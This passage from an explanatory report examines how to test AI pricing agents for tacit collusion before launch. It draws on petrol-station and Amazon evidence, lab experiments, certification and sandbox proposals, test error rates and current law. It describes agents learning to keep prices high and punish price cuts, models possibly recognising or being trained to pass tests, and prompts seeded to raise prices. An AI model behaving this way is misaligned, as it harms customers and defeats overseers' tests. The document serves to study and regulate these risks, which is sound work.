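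The same method could be useful for a pricing agent already running. If a rival's price strongly predicts the agent's price in the live market but not in the sandbox, the simulated rival is probably unrealistic or the agent is not receiving the same data. Oxera also recommends checking combinations of factors and repeating the analysis for separate product categories. An agent might respond to rivals only when its stock is high, for example, or only in the most competitive categories.

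Close agreement would be weaker evidence, because two agents that always charge 0.05 less than their rival depend on its price to the same extent, even if one sells at 1.50 and the other at 1.90. The method also measures how well a rival's price predicts an agent's price, which may differ from how much it influences that price. If wholesale costs push all prices up together and the analyst leaves them out, the rival's price will appear to matter even for an agent that never sees it.

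Stable collusion would be especially hard to assess this way. Many pairs of Q-learners in the 2020 experiment settled on constant prices. If the price never changes, the analysis has no changes to predict and cannot detect the threat of punishment that may be keeping the price high. The tester would have to disturb the market, for example by forcing a price cut, which is easy in a sandbox but costly in a real shop.

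An agent that has not been launched has made no live decisions to compare with the sandbox's results. The firm could instead run its current pricing program in the sandbox and compare the results with that program's sales and price records. If the sandbox cannot reproduce what the current program did, there is little reason to trust its forecast for the new agent. A match would support the market model, but only for the prices the current program charged and the reactions they provoked.

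## What real markets and human experiments show

Firms have used pricing software for years, so researchers can check whether real prices have moved as the simulations predict. But outsiders rarely know which firms use the software, how it works, or what prices would have been without it, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public office, which passes it on to apps and websites. This helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also shows every station what its rivals charge. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

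Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. Since no public list shows which stations bought the software, they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. They tracked four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of reactions to rivals, and how strongly prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week when a station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they classed the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this criterion, most of them in the summer of 2017.

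Stations that adopted the software may have differed from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may subsidise software for all its stations, regardless of conditions at any one station.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised petrol stations' margins by about 15 per cent on average, but stations without a local rival gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the algorithms, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did. Better demand forecasts cannot easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped stations without rivals.

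The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. MSI's announcement of a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), puts the rise at 30 per cent where all stations adopted. In a working paper with the same title as the published study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported 38 per cent for markets with two stations. Prices there rose by about 4 cents a litre, or roughly 3 per cent on a starting price of 1.30 euros.

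### Whether the stations learned to collude

Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This would make undercutting less profitable, as in the simulated price wars. The method partly explains the faster responses, because stations that began reacting faster to rivals were more likely to be classified as adopters. It does not explain the difference between cuts and rises, which is therefore better evidence.

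In the 2021 working paper, margins did not start to rise until about a year after all stations in a market had adopted the algorithms. Assad and colleagues suggest that the algorithms needed this time to learn tacit collusion. A station that changed its price ten times a day would get 3,650 rounds in a year. Q-learners needed about 40,000 rounds to rebuild collusion with a new rival and about 1.5 million to learn it from scratch. The stations' software would therefore have had to learn much faster than a Q-learner or do much of its learning beforehand. Learning beforehand is plausible because, according to Clark and Ershov, such software first trains on past prices, sales and costs. But the delay could also have a human cause, such as managers only gradually letting the software charge more.

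The method for identifying adopters leaves room for error, and the average effect depends on the definition used. The working paper, which used three measures instead of four, classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and found that margins rose by an average of 9 per cent. But both versions found higher margins only where all local rivals had adopted.

It would be a more serious problem if some brands changed their pricing policy in 2017 for other reasons. If a head office took over pricing from its stations, for example, many stations would show breaks at once, and the study would attribute any rise in margins to the software. The working paper checked for this by predicting adoption from local broadband quality instead of brand, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. This is reassuring, though better broadband may also help drivers compare prices.

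It is also unknown whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices without any learning. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software.

### Online shops that follow fixed rules

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that sellers on Amazon cut their prices by 17 per cent on average when they began using automatic repricing tools, and that market prices fell by about 10 per cent. But the tools' suppliers have also developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow, and Musolff finds that rivals do raise their prices in response.

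Pricing tools on Amazon mostly follow fixed rules, so their effects are weak evidence about learning agents. People designed the pricing pattern these tools produce, while Klein's Q-learners learned a similar one, the Edgeworth cycle, on their own.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices much more often than others and responded automatically to rivals. In the paper's model, firms choose rules that react to rivals' prices, and prices can rise even though no firm learns or colludes.

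Suppose one retailer reprices once a week and its rival every hour. The slow retailer knows its rival will respond to any price cut almost at once, so it may do better to keep a high price and let the rival undercut it, like the firm that held its price at 1.65 in the price-leadership example. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law cannot solve this problem because the firms are not colluding.

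### Why rental software is a different case

Many American landlords use software that recommends rents. Clark and Ershov report that tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, a supplier of such software, claiming that the software let property owners coordinate on higher rents. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence that such software both harmed competition and brought benefits, such as rents that followed the economy more closely.

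The mechanism alleged in rental software differs from the one in the simulations. Simulated agents belong to separate firms and see at most their rivals' prices. Rental software that pools landlords' private data can recommend high rents to all of them without any agent learning to punish price cuts. Rent levels would therefore neither confirm nor refute the simulations. According to The Sling, a publication on competition policy, there is no obvious sharing of sensitive data among Amazon's repricing tools, although suppliers advertise that the tools avoid price wars. Some lawmakers want separate rules for shared software.

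### Whether firms use the algorithms that researchers simulate

Sceptics argue that the simulations test software that hardly any firms use. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, say that commercial tools mostly forecast demand or automate a simple rule, such as matching the cheapest rival. Better forecasts can even weaken collusion, because undercutting rivals is most profitable when demand is high.

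Gautier, Ittoo and van Cleynenbreugel (2023), in *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet*, add that reinforcement learners need careful tuning and often leave out important factors such as seasons and advertising. They think simpler statistics combined with human expertise are good enough for most companies. They also read the German result as a failure to compete, not as evidence of collusion.

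There is some evidence that firms use learning algorithms. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, cites a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that used a form of Q-learning, and a Chinese hotel group that set discounts by reinforcement learning. In a survey of companies that sell repricing tools, also cited by Werner, 27 per cent said that their algorithms learned by themselves, while 44 per cent used fixed rules or other simpler methods. These are shares of suppliers, and some tools may have far more users than others, so the shares of firms using each type of algorithm could be different.

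Estimates of how many sellers use pricing algorithms vary widely, even for a single marketplace. Citing the same 2016 study of Amazon, Werner reports that a third of the sellers of the most popular products used some pricing algorithm, while Hansen, Misra and Pai report that 2.4 per cent of sellers used one that considers rivals' prices.

The sceptics are probably right about Q-learning, but their argument is weaker against language models, which need no special training to set a price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed rules still dominate online commerce. But it notes that several suppliers now offer fully autonomous repricing, and that Amazon's assistant for sellers can change prices with the seller's approval.

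Simple rules can also raise prices. In a two-week experiment by Miklós-Thal, Tucker and a colleague, business students sold products in markets of three. Average prices were above the competitive level even when the students set them by hand, and higher still when they could use rules that matched, undercut or exceeded a rival's price. About 35 per cent still set prices by hand when rules were available.

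### Comparing algorithms with people

Most simulations compare agents' prices with the competitive price, but an agent often replaces a person, who may already be charging more than that. Werner had Q-learners and people play the same pricing game. Two or three sellers of an identical product, which cost nothing to make, each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Each of 60 simulated customers bought one unit from the cheapest seller if its price was 4 or less. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4.

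| Sellers | Average price with two sellers | Average price with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Q-learners trained together | 3.97 | 2.26 |

A simulation alone would show two Q-learners charging 3.97, which is 2.97 above the competitive price of 1. But experienced people already charged 2.84, so replacing them with Q-learners would raise the price by only 1.13. With three sellers, the Q-learners' prices did not differ significantly from those of experienced people.

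The Q-learners had far more practice than the people, who played 53 rounds over the three games. With the settings used for two Q-learners, chosen from 10,000 combinations, the exploration rate would take about 390 million rounds to fall to 2 per cent, or more than 700 years at one price a minute. Werner found similar results with other settings, but a firm would still have to train such an agent offline.

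Hillenbrand and colleagues also used a human baseline. They had 483 pairs of people design pricing rules, which then competed for 50 periods at prices from 2 to 10. When people had no advice or ready-made rules, the market price averaged 3.43, well above the competitive price of 2. When language models designed the rules, prices depended strongly on the model. GLM-5 with reasoning turned on reached higher prices than any human group, while Llama 3.3 stayed below the human baseline of 3.43. A mixed pool of five model configurations averaged 3.55, which was not significantly different from that baseline.

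### How the adoption rate changes the forecast

A forecast also has to account for firms that do not adopt the agent. Werner matched people with a trained Q-learner that had stopped learning. The algorithm used the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, so after a price cut it charged 1 until every seller had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4.

In markets with one person and one Q-learner, the price averaged 2.61, not significantly different from the average of 2.48 for two people across all three games. Markets with two people and one Q-learner averaged 1.32, compared with 1.86 for three people, but this difference was only weakly significant. Markets with one person and two Q-learners averaged 2.48.

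Suppose a share $a$ of firms adopts the algorithm, independently of what their rivals do. The expected price in a market with two sellers is then

$$\bar p(a)=a^2p_{AA}+2a(1-a)\,p_{AH}+(1-a)^2p_{HH}$$

where $p_{AA}$ is the price with two algorithms, $p_{AH}$ the price with one algorithm and one person, and $p_{HH}$ the price with two people. Werner's averages, and the corresponding calculation for three sellers, give these forecasts:

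| Share of firms using the algorithm | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| 20% | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 2.92 | 1.94 |
| 80% | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| All | 3.97 | 2.26 |

When 20 per cent of sellers adopt an algorithm, the average price rises only slightly in markets with two sellers and may fall in markets with three. If the German stations had adopted at random at that rate, both stations would have been adopters in only 4 per cent of two-station markets. A 40 per cent rise in margins in those markets would have raised the average margin across all two-station markets by only 1.6 per cent. Because adoption depended on brand, the real share of markets with two adopters may have been quite different.

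Competing firms may also choose different kinds of pricing software. Wang and colleagues derive conditions under which one firm prefers a reinforcement learner while its rival prefers a fixed rule. Under those conditions, a test would have to include both.

### Whether people hand pricing to an algorithm

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let people decide whether to use Werner's Q-learner. The 300 participants played five games in Werner's two-seller market. One group always set its own prices. Another could let the algorithm set prices for a whole game, and a third could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and override them.

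Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants chose the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. People used it more when they could override it, but use declined in both groups as they gained experience. In the first game, prices were about 3.16 in the group that could hand over pricing and 2.52 in the group without an algorithm. By the fifth game, the group without an algorithm had the highest prices, averaging 3.12, compared with 2.72 when people could hand over pricing and 2.22 when they could get recommendations.

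On average, sellers earned more by handing pricing to the algorithm, whatever their rival did. If both sellers did so, each earned 120 per round. If only one did, it earned 57 and its rival 95. If neither did, each earned 50. But some people who set their own prices repeatedly exploited the algorithm. They undercut it at a price of 3 to earn 180, then charged 1 for a round so that it would return to 4. This pattern brings in an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 they would have earned by cooperating, and leaves the algorithm's owner with only 15. It occurred in about 35 per cent of markets with one person and one algorithm.

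The researchers think these participants cared more about beating their rival than about maximising their own profit. Firms may have less reason to give up profit to beat a rival, so the experiment may understate how long they would keep a collusive algorithm.

People who received recommendations lowered prices in another way, by not always following them. When the algorithm recommended charging 1 after a price cut, they often charged more, which delayed the return to 4. They also undercut when it recommended 4. Testing the algorithm against copies of itself would have shown almost perfect collusion and missed both behaviours.

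### Simulated predictions beside real prices

| Simulated prediction | Finding in real markets | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learners trained together keep prices well above the competitive level | Margins rose by 30 to 40% where all local petrol stations adopted | Matches | Cannot be compared |
| A trained Q-learner gains little at first against an unfamiliar rival | Margins did not rise where only some local stations adopted | Matches | Roughly matches, near zero in both |
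| Q-learners answer price cuts with cuts | Stations became more likely to do so where all had adopted | Matches | Cannot be compared |
| Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of rounds to collude | Margins began to rise after about a year | Matches, since both show a delay | Does not match unless stations repriced hundreds of times a day or trained the software beforehand |
| Q-learners with many possible prices undercut each other, then jump back up | Some Amazon tools regularly reset prices upwards | Matches | Cannot be compared |
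| Learning agents raise prices in self-play | Amazon prices fell when sellers adopted repricing tools | Cannot be compared, because the tools mostly followed fixed rules | Cannot be compared |
| Separate agents learn to keep prices high | Rental software may have raised rents by pooling data | Cannot be compared | Cannot be compared |

The one rough match in size is an effect near zero, which many other models would also predict.

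The rise in German margins is hard to compare with the Q-learning results because the German study measured it from what stations charged before, which may already have been above the competitive level. In the worked example, a margin 40 per cent above the competitive one means a price of about 1.66 and a profit gain of 0.61, not far below the 0.85 of the 2020 experiment. If the stations' earlier prices already corresponded to a profit gain of 0.30, the same rise would take it to about 0.88. Nobody knows which starting point is right, and demand for petrol may not resemble demand in the example at all.

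The comparison is also retrospective, since the software reached German stations in 2017 and researchers later used the 2020 simulations to interpret what had happened. Economists have checked merger simulations against later prices, but there seems to be no published case of anyone recording a forecast for a particular pricing agent before its launch and checking it afterwards.

The closest equivalents come from laboratory experiments. Werner registered two predictions before the experiment, based partly on earlier simulations. The first was that prices would be lower with three sellers than with two. This was correct for both people and algorithms, although for people the difference was no longer significant by the third game. The second, that prices would rise with the share of algorithms, was only partly correct. With two sellers, prices rose significantly only when both were algorithms,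 and with three sellers, having one algorithm among them seemed to lower prices. Normann and colleagues predicted that access to a collusive algorithm would raise prices, but by the last game it had lowered them.

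## Proposals and rules for testing pricing algorithms before launch

The accuracy a test needs depends on what happens to an algorithm that fails it. A rough forecast may justify a closer look at a firm's software, but banning the software requires better evidence.

Four proposals would use tests in different ways. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing algorithms with certain properties. The competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, suggested a "collusion incubator" for studying how algorithms come to collude. Van Cleynenbreugel (2024), in *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement*, proposed an "antitrust sandbox", which is a supervised trial with real customers, not a simulation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues for certification.

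| Proposal | Who tests | What they test | What counts as failure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Investigators, and firms checking themselves | The algorithm's code, or its prices in response to trial inputs | A banned property, such as punishing price cuts | The firm is liable |
| Incubator | Competition authorities | Many algorithms in simulated markets | Nothing, since no firm is on trial | Authorities learn where to look and what might help |
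| Antitrust sandbox | An authority together with the firm | The firm's algorithm in a real market | A measure of harm that the authority sets in advance | The firm keeps, changes or drops the algorithm |
| Certification | Not yet specified, but the firm must supply the evidence | An AI agent with a fixed prompt, against varied rivals | Profits above the competitive level, or irrational prices | The agent may not set prices |

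### A ban on collusive algorithms

Courts look for communication between firms because they cannot see a manager's strategy, but they could, at least in principle, inspect an algorithm's. Harrington therefore proposed making the strategy itself illegal. A firm would be liable if its algorithm had a banned property, even if nobody at the firm had contacted a competitor or expected the algorithm to collude.

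An investigator could look for the property by reading the code. This can work for a Q-learner, whose table gives its price after every combination of past prices. A neural network's code reveals much less, so the investigator would feed it trial inputs and record the prices it sets. Since nobody could try every input, Harrington suggests taking a representative sample of cost and demand conditions and changing only the rivals' prices within each.

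An investigator who tests a pricing algorithm with trial inputs still needs a market model. Suppose an agent in the market of the worked example usually charges 1.70, and the investigator gives it a trial input in which its rival has just cut its price to 1.60. The most profitable immediate reply is about 1.53, which earns the agent 27.77. An agent that charges 1.53 may simply be competing. One that charges 1.40 earns only 25.97, so it is either punishing its rival or pricing badly. The investigator needs a demand formula to work out which reply is most profitable, and so to tell these cases apart.

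Harrington thought the law might be able to ban collusive properties without banning useful ones. Firms automate pricing to estimate demand, react quickly to changes and offer personal prices, and none of this requires influencing what rivals charge next. Random price experiments and personal discounts make collusion harder. But useful and harmful behaviour can look alike, because an algorithm that responds to a rival's price cut to keep its customers also makes the cut less attractive to the rival. Harrington therefore did not suggest banning every algorithm that responds to rivals' prices.

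Harrington outlined a research programme to find properties worth banning. Researchers would simulate markets in which some algorithms end up competing and others colluding, then look for properties that only the colluding ones have. They would rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden, to check that high prices become rarer and that competitive prices stay the same.

Such properties may be difficult to find, because Q-learners that settle on the same high price can react quite differently to price cuts. A ban on punishment would also miss algorithms that keep prices high without it.

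If an algorithm keeps learning, the version an investigator tests may not be the one that set last year's prices. Harrington suggests that firms could program their algorithms to check themselves regularly for the banned property. US law might already allow such a ban. The Sherman Act covers collusion only when there is an agreement, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which Harrington thinks could include using a collusive algorithm.

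### An incubator for studying collusion

The incubator would run much the same simulations as Harrington's research programme, but its purpose is to show authorities which conditions lead to tacit collusion and which measures disrupt it.

Secret discounts are one measure whose effect is hard to predict. As Ezrachi and Stucke point out, if visible prices help sellers collude, secret discounts should undermine collusion, because a rival cannot respond to a discount it never sees. But sellers with detailed customer data could offer discounts only to the customers they expect to be most profitable, while everyone else would keep paying the high posted price.

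An authority could compare simulated markets with and without secret discounts. The standard logit market would need changes first, because firms in it cannot charge different customers different prices. No firm would lose its software if the result were wrong.

### A supervised trial in a real market

Under Van Cleynenbreugel's proposal, a firm would apply to the competition authority and give it technical and economic information about its algorithm. A team of computer experts, economists and lawyers would then monitor the algorithm for a limited time in a limited area. At the end, the firm would continue with the algorithm, modify it or abandon it. Financial regulators already run similar trials for new products, and Greece's competition authority has a sandbox for sustainability agreements between firms.

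Unlike a simulation, a live trial has real rivals and doesn't require anyone to guess how customers will respond. But the authority would have to estimate the competitive price.

Petrol companies have already run trials of this sort for their own purposes. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a *Wall Street Journal* report on a2i Systems, a Danish supplier of petrol-pricing software. Stations that used the software had margins 5 per cent higher on average than a control group. The supplier also advertised that it had helped Denmark's leading petrol chain with price wars, which the chain wanted to make cheaper or avoid. The higher margins might have come from charging more to customers who did not mind paying it, or from softer competition with nearby stations. Comparing margins alone could not separate these explanations, so an authority would also need to see how rival stations responded.

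The length of the trial is another difficulty. Van Cleynenbreugel warns against making it too short or too long and would like the law to set limits. In three months, an agent that reprices once a day sets about 90 prices, and one that reprices every 15 minutes sets about 8,600. Q-learners that met an unfamiliar rival needed roughly 40,000 rounds to rebuild collusion, and German petrol margins began to rise only about a year after all local stations had adopted the software. A three-month trial could have produced a favourable report in both cases.

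Firms also need a reason to take part. Van Cleynenbreugel suggests immunity from fines, or limits on private lawsuits, while the trial runs. Without protection few firms would apply, but limits on lawsuits could leave customers unable to recover what they overpaid. The firms that volunteer may also be those with the least to hide. Van Cleynenbreugel would admit only firms that have already taken steps to comply with competition law, so the results would be weak evidence about the rest.

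### A certificate for AI pricing agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes reversing the burden of proof. The law would presume that an AI reasoning agent will collude, and a firm could let one set prices only after showing, from the agent's behaviour, that it does not undermine competition. The paper sets out several requirements but does not design a full test.

The test markets must be secret and change frequently, because developers could otherwise train a model to do well in them. That requirement would rule out the market from the 2020 experiment. But a firm that fails needs to know enough about the test to challenge the result, and each challenge would reveal part of the test.

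Testers would score the agent's earnings, using the profit gain, and ignore what it writes about its intentions. They would also require rational prices close to the competitive level, to catch agents that overcharge customers without earning much from it.

The agent would face varied rivals, including copies of itself and programs already known to collude or compete. Testing it only against copies of itself can mislead, as the experiments with mixed sellers showed. But the profit gain is harder to interpret when the rival is collusive. In the price-leadership example, the rival holds its price at 1.65 and the agent charges 1.55. The two firms earn 26.9 on average, a profit gain of about 0.40, even though the agent is undercutting its rival as a competitive firm would. A fairer test would measure only how far the agent's price exceeds its best immediate reply to each rival.

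Finally, the certificate would apply to a fixed prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal workings would void it, much as modifying a product can void its safety certificate. Fixing the template makes sense because one sentence can change prices a lot, but the firm would still fill in the template's blanks. It could fill the space for past prices with a record of profitable cooperation, like the one that raised GPT-5 mini's prices. The certificate would therefore also have to cover the data and the model version.

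The paper leaves open how broad a certificate should be. A narrow one might cover a single product, prompt, price range and region, so a shop with 1,000 products in five regions would need 5,000 certificates. A broad one would cover a model in all its uses. It would cost less, but it assumes that behaviour in a few test markets carries over to the rest. The researchers are encouraged that their method of steering a model's activations towards competition also worked at other price levels and in another family of models. This is evidence that a remedy transfers between simulated markets, but it does not show that a test result transfers to a real one.

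The paper suggests checking a model's internal activations for signs that it recognises the test. A certifier would need access to the model itself, which a shop that rents a closed model over the internet could not provide.

### What a failed test means

A fairly accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms if few algorithms are collusive. Suppose 1,000 algorithms are tested. The test flags 90 per cent of those that would keep prices high in the real market and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that would not.

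| Share that is truly collusive | Collusive algorithms that fail | Competitive algorithms that fail | Chance that a failed algorithm is collusive | Collusive algorithms that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50 |

The test is equally accurate in every row. Only the share of collusive algorithms changes, and with it the meaning of a failure. In general,

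$$\frac{P(\text{collusive}\mid\text{fails})}{P(\text{competitive}\mid\text{fails})}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{collusive})}{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{competitive})}$$

where $s$ is the share of collusive algorithms. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Harrington uses it to judge which properties the law should ban. A high ratio is desirable, but the highest possible one is not, because a ban narrow enough never to catch a competitive algorithm would probably also miss most collusive ones.

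A false alarm deprives a firm of useful software and may deprive its customers of lower prices, while a miss leaves customers paying too much. If 5 per cent of algorithms are collusive, banning every algorithm that fails the test stops 45 collusive ones but also blocks 95 competitive ones. The ban is worthwhile only if letting a collusive algorithm through does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a competitive one. If only 1 per cent are collusive, letting one through would have to do more than 11 times as much harm.

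Testing an algorithm again after it fails costs less than banning it. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, about 40 of the 45 collusive algorithms and 10 of the 95 competitive ones would fail again, so four fifths of those that failed twice would be collusive. But the errors may well not be independent, because a competitive algorithm that failed due to a wrong demand formula will probably fail again if the second test uses the same formula. The second test should therefore use a different market model and different rivals.

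Firms could exploit the test's misses by submitting several versions of a collusive agent. If a firm submitted seven and the test made independent errors on each, the chance of at least one passing would be 52 per cent. A certifier would have to limit the number of attempts, or take all of them into account when judging the one that passed.

These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure them, researchers would need to run the test on a set of algorithms whose effect on real prices is already known. The share of algorithms that collude is equally uncertain, and it depends on the rivals they face as well as on the software.

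### Whether a pass can show that an agent is safe

A common objection to any testing regime is that a test can reveal collusion but cannot prove its absence. The number of possible situations supports this objection. A tester can check all 225 situations that the Q-learners of 2020 could face, but an agent that sees the last 100 periods of the same market can face about $10^{235}$, not counting the variations added by any notes it writes. Collusion might appear in any situation the tester leaves out.

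The usual reply is that a test can be useful without proving anything. In the example where 5 per cent of algorithms were collusive, only 0.6 per cent of those that passed the test were collusive. Testers can also use repeated runs to put an upper limit on how often an agent colludes. If it does not collude in any of 300 randomly chosen runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would collude in fewer than 1 per cent of such runs, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05.

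The main weakness is that the limit applies only to "such runs", meaning runs in markets like those the tester sampled. A firm can keep the agent closer to the tested conditions, for example by capping its prices or limiting the data it receives. If the agent later operates outside those conditions, the firm should test it again.

The first half of the objection gives tests too much credit, because an agent that colludes in a simulated market may still compete in the real one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* responds that this complaint applies to every simulation and, taken to its conclusion, would rule out any oversight of markets. That is an overstatement, because authorities can also study real prices after launch. The paper's stronger argument is that authorities may then be unable to tell whether high prices come from collusion or from the market's structure. Researchers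 can separate the two in a simulation by changing the agents while keeping the market the same.

### Testing duties that already exist

Lawmakers already require tests of algorithms before launch in financial markets. Since 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms in the EU to test trading algorithms before first use and before any substantial update. Firms must do much of this testing in an environment separate from their live trading systems. They must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading, even in stressed markets. They must also set limits before launch, such as on the number and value of orders.

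In a yearly review, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. A related rule requires trading venues to have their members certify that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly trading.

These tests look for malfunctions, so they could miss an algorithm that colludes without malfunctioning. If several firms' algorithms learned to keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, each could still pass its stress tests, follow all the venue's rules and trade in an orderly way. Firms must monitor their live trading for market manipulation, but the rules do not require them to simulate how their algorithms would interact with their rivals' when setting prices.

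The regulation still offers a model for pricing software. Under it, the firm does the testing, repeats it after major changes and limits what the algorithm can do once it is live. A collusion test could work the same way. However, while a firm can check for malfunctions using only its own software, it also needs realistic versions of its rivals' software to check for collusion.

### Sandboxes under the AI Act

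The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also provides for sandboxes. It defines them as controlled frameworks in which a developer can build, train and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, in some cases under real-world conditions. As adopted in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one in operation by August 2026.

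Taking part is voluntary. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority writes a report at the end. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act but remains liable for damage to others. The protection covers fines under other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on compliance.

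A firm could in principle bring a pricing agent to such a sandbox, but the Act does not require testing for collusion. It focuses mainly on health, safety and fundamental rights. Van Cleynenbreugel notes that a system may break competition law even if it complies with the AI Act and has been through one of its sandboxes.

The Act requires testing before sale only for uses it lists as "high-risk". The list includes software that sets the price of life or health insurance for individuals, but not software that sets prices in an online shop. Even for insurance, the tests cover harm to individuals, such as discrimination, but not whether insurers' algorithms would keep one another's prices high.

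### Pricing law in December 2026

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, concerns "common pricing algorithms", which are methods used by two or more parties that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. Using or distributing one is illegal as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces somebody into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. These provisions don't cover two firms that independently use separate agents. A tool that both firms get from the same supplier may count as a common pricing algorithm, but using it is still legal without a conspiracy or coercion.

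The bill also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law. A complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible and does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, though the plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy later. The bill does not require firms to test anything, although *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* cites it as a sign of momentum towards certification.

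New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, is stricter but covers only housing. It applies to software that collects data such as rents or occupancy from several landlords, processes them and recommends rents or lease terms. It is illegal to knowingly or recklessly set rents by the software's recommendations or supply it to coordinate landlords, even if the landlords have not spoken to one another. Because the law defines the offence by how the software works, a court can decide a case without simulating the market. A landlord's own agent that learned to react to its neighbours' rents would fall outside this definition, since it does not pool their data.

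The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on exclusionary abuses cover powerful firms that shut out competitors. Several firms can hold a dominant position together, and tacit coordination may be enough to establish one. The Commission has rarely pursued cases of joint dominance but expects that algorithms may lead to more of them. It warns that algorithms from platforms or other suppliers may help even dissimilar firms to coordinate, and that AI can make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, however, collusion did not last between separately trained Q-learners with unequal costs, so the warning about dissimilar firms may hold only if the firms share a supplier.

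To establish this kind of joint dominance, the European Commission examines whether the firms could reach a common understanding, monitor one another and deter deviations from it, and whether outsiders could disrupt it. The Commission must show that a credible deterrent exists, but not that any firm threatened or carried out retaliation. A simulation with the firms' actual agents could help test for such a deterrent, because an investigator could force one agent to cut its price and observe how the others respond.

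Joint dominance is not illegal in itself, though. To commit an abuse under these guidelines, the firms would also have to exclude competitors, for example by driving out a new entrant. High prices alone would be a different kind of abuse.

The European Commission's guidelines replaced guidance from 2009, and national authorities and courts can use them as a reference, according to the Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). But they bind only the Commission, according to *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) from Finland's competition authority (KKV). They therefore cannot oblige a firm to test its software.

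France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined AI agents, including those that help people shop, in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Companies and other groups it consulted mentioned the risk of algorithmic collusion. Its press release, *AI agents*, adds that this risk could materialise if agents begin to take part in price negotiations. The authority wants regulators to apply existing law fully and try non-binding measures before new legislation, which it says should come from the EU. None of its six recommendations proposes a collusion test.

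One of them encourages technical analysis of AI agents, including pilot projects, which could include pricing simulations. The Autorité de la concurrence has already run an experiment with two agents, but it studied how they recommend products and refer to sources, not how they set prices. According to its figures, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the market for AI agents in May 2026. If sellers choose from the same few suppliers, testing an agent against copies of itself is less artificial than it may seem.

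None of these laws, guidelines or opinions requires a firm to simulate collusion before it launches a pricing agent.

### Comparing penalties in a simulated market

Lawmakers considering a new rule can use simulations without testing any particular firm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compared three ways of discouraging high prices among DeepSeek-V3.1 agents: warning them in the prompt, deducting expected damages from their profits, and adding an active new entrant to the market. The researchers used both the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt.

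The expected-damages rule draws on an earlier model by Harrington of a cartel that might be caught. In that model, a fixed fine alone does not change the price that the cartel eventually charges, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The market of the worked example shows why. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a firm has to pay and $\gamma$ the multiple of the overcharge that it must then pay. Its expected profit per period is

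$$(p-c)\,q-\rho\,\gamma\,(p-p^N)\,q .$$

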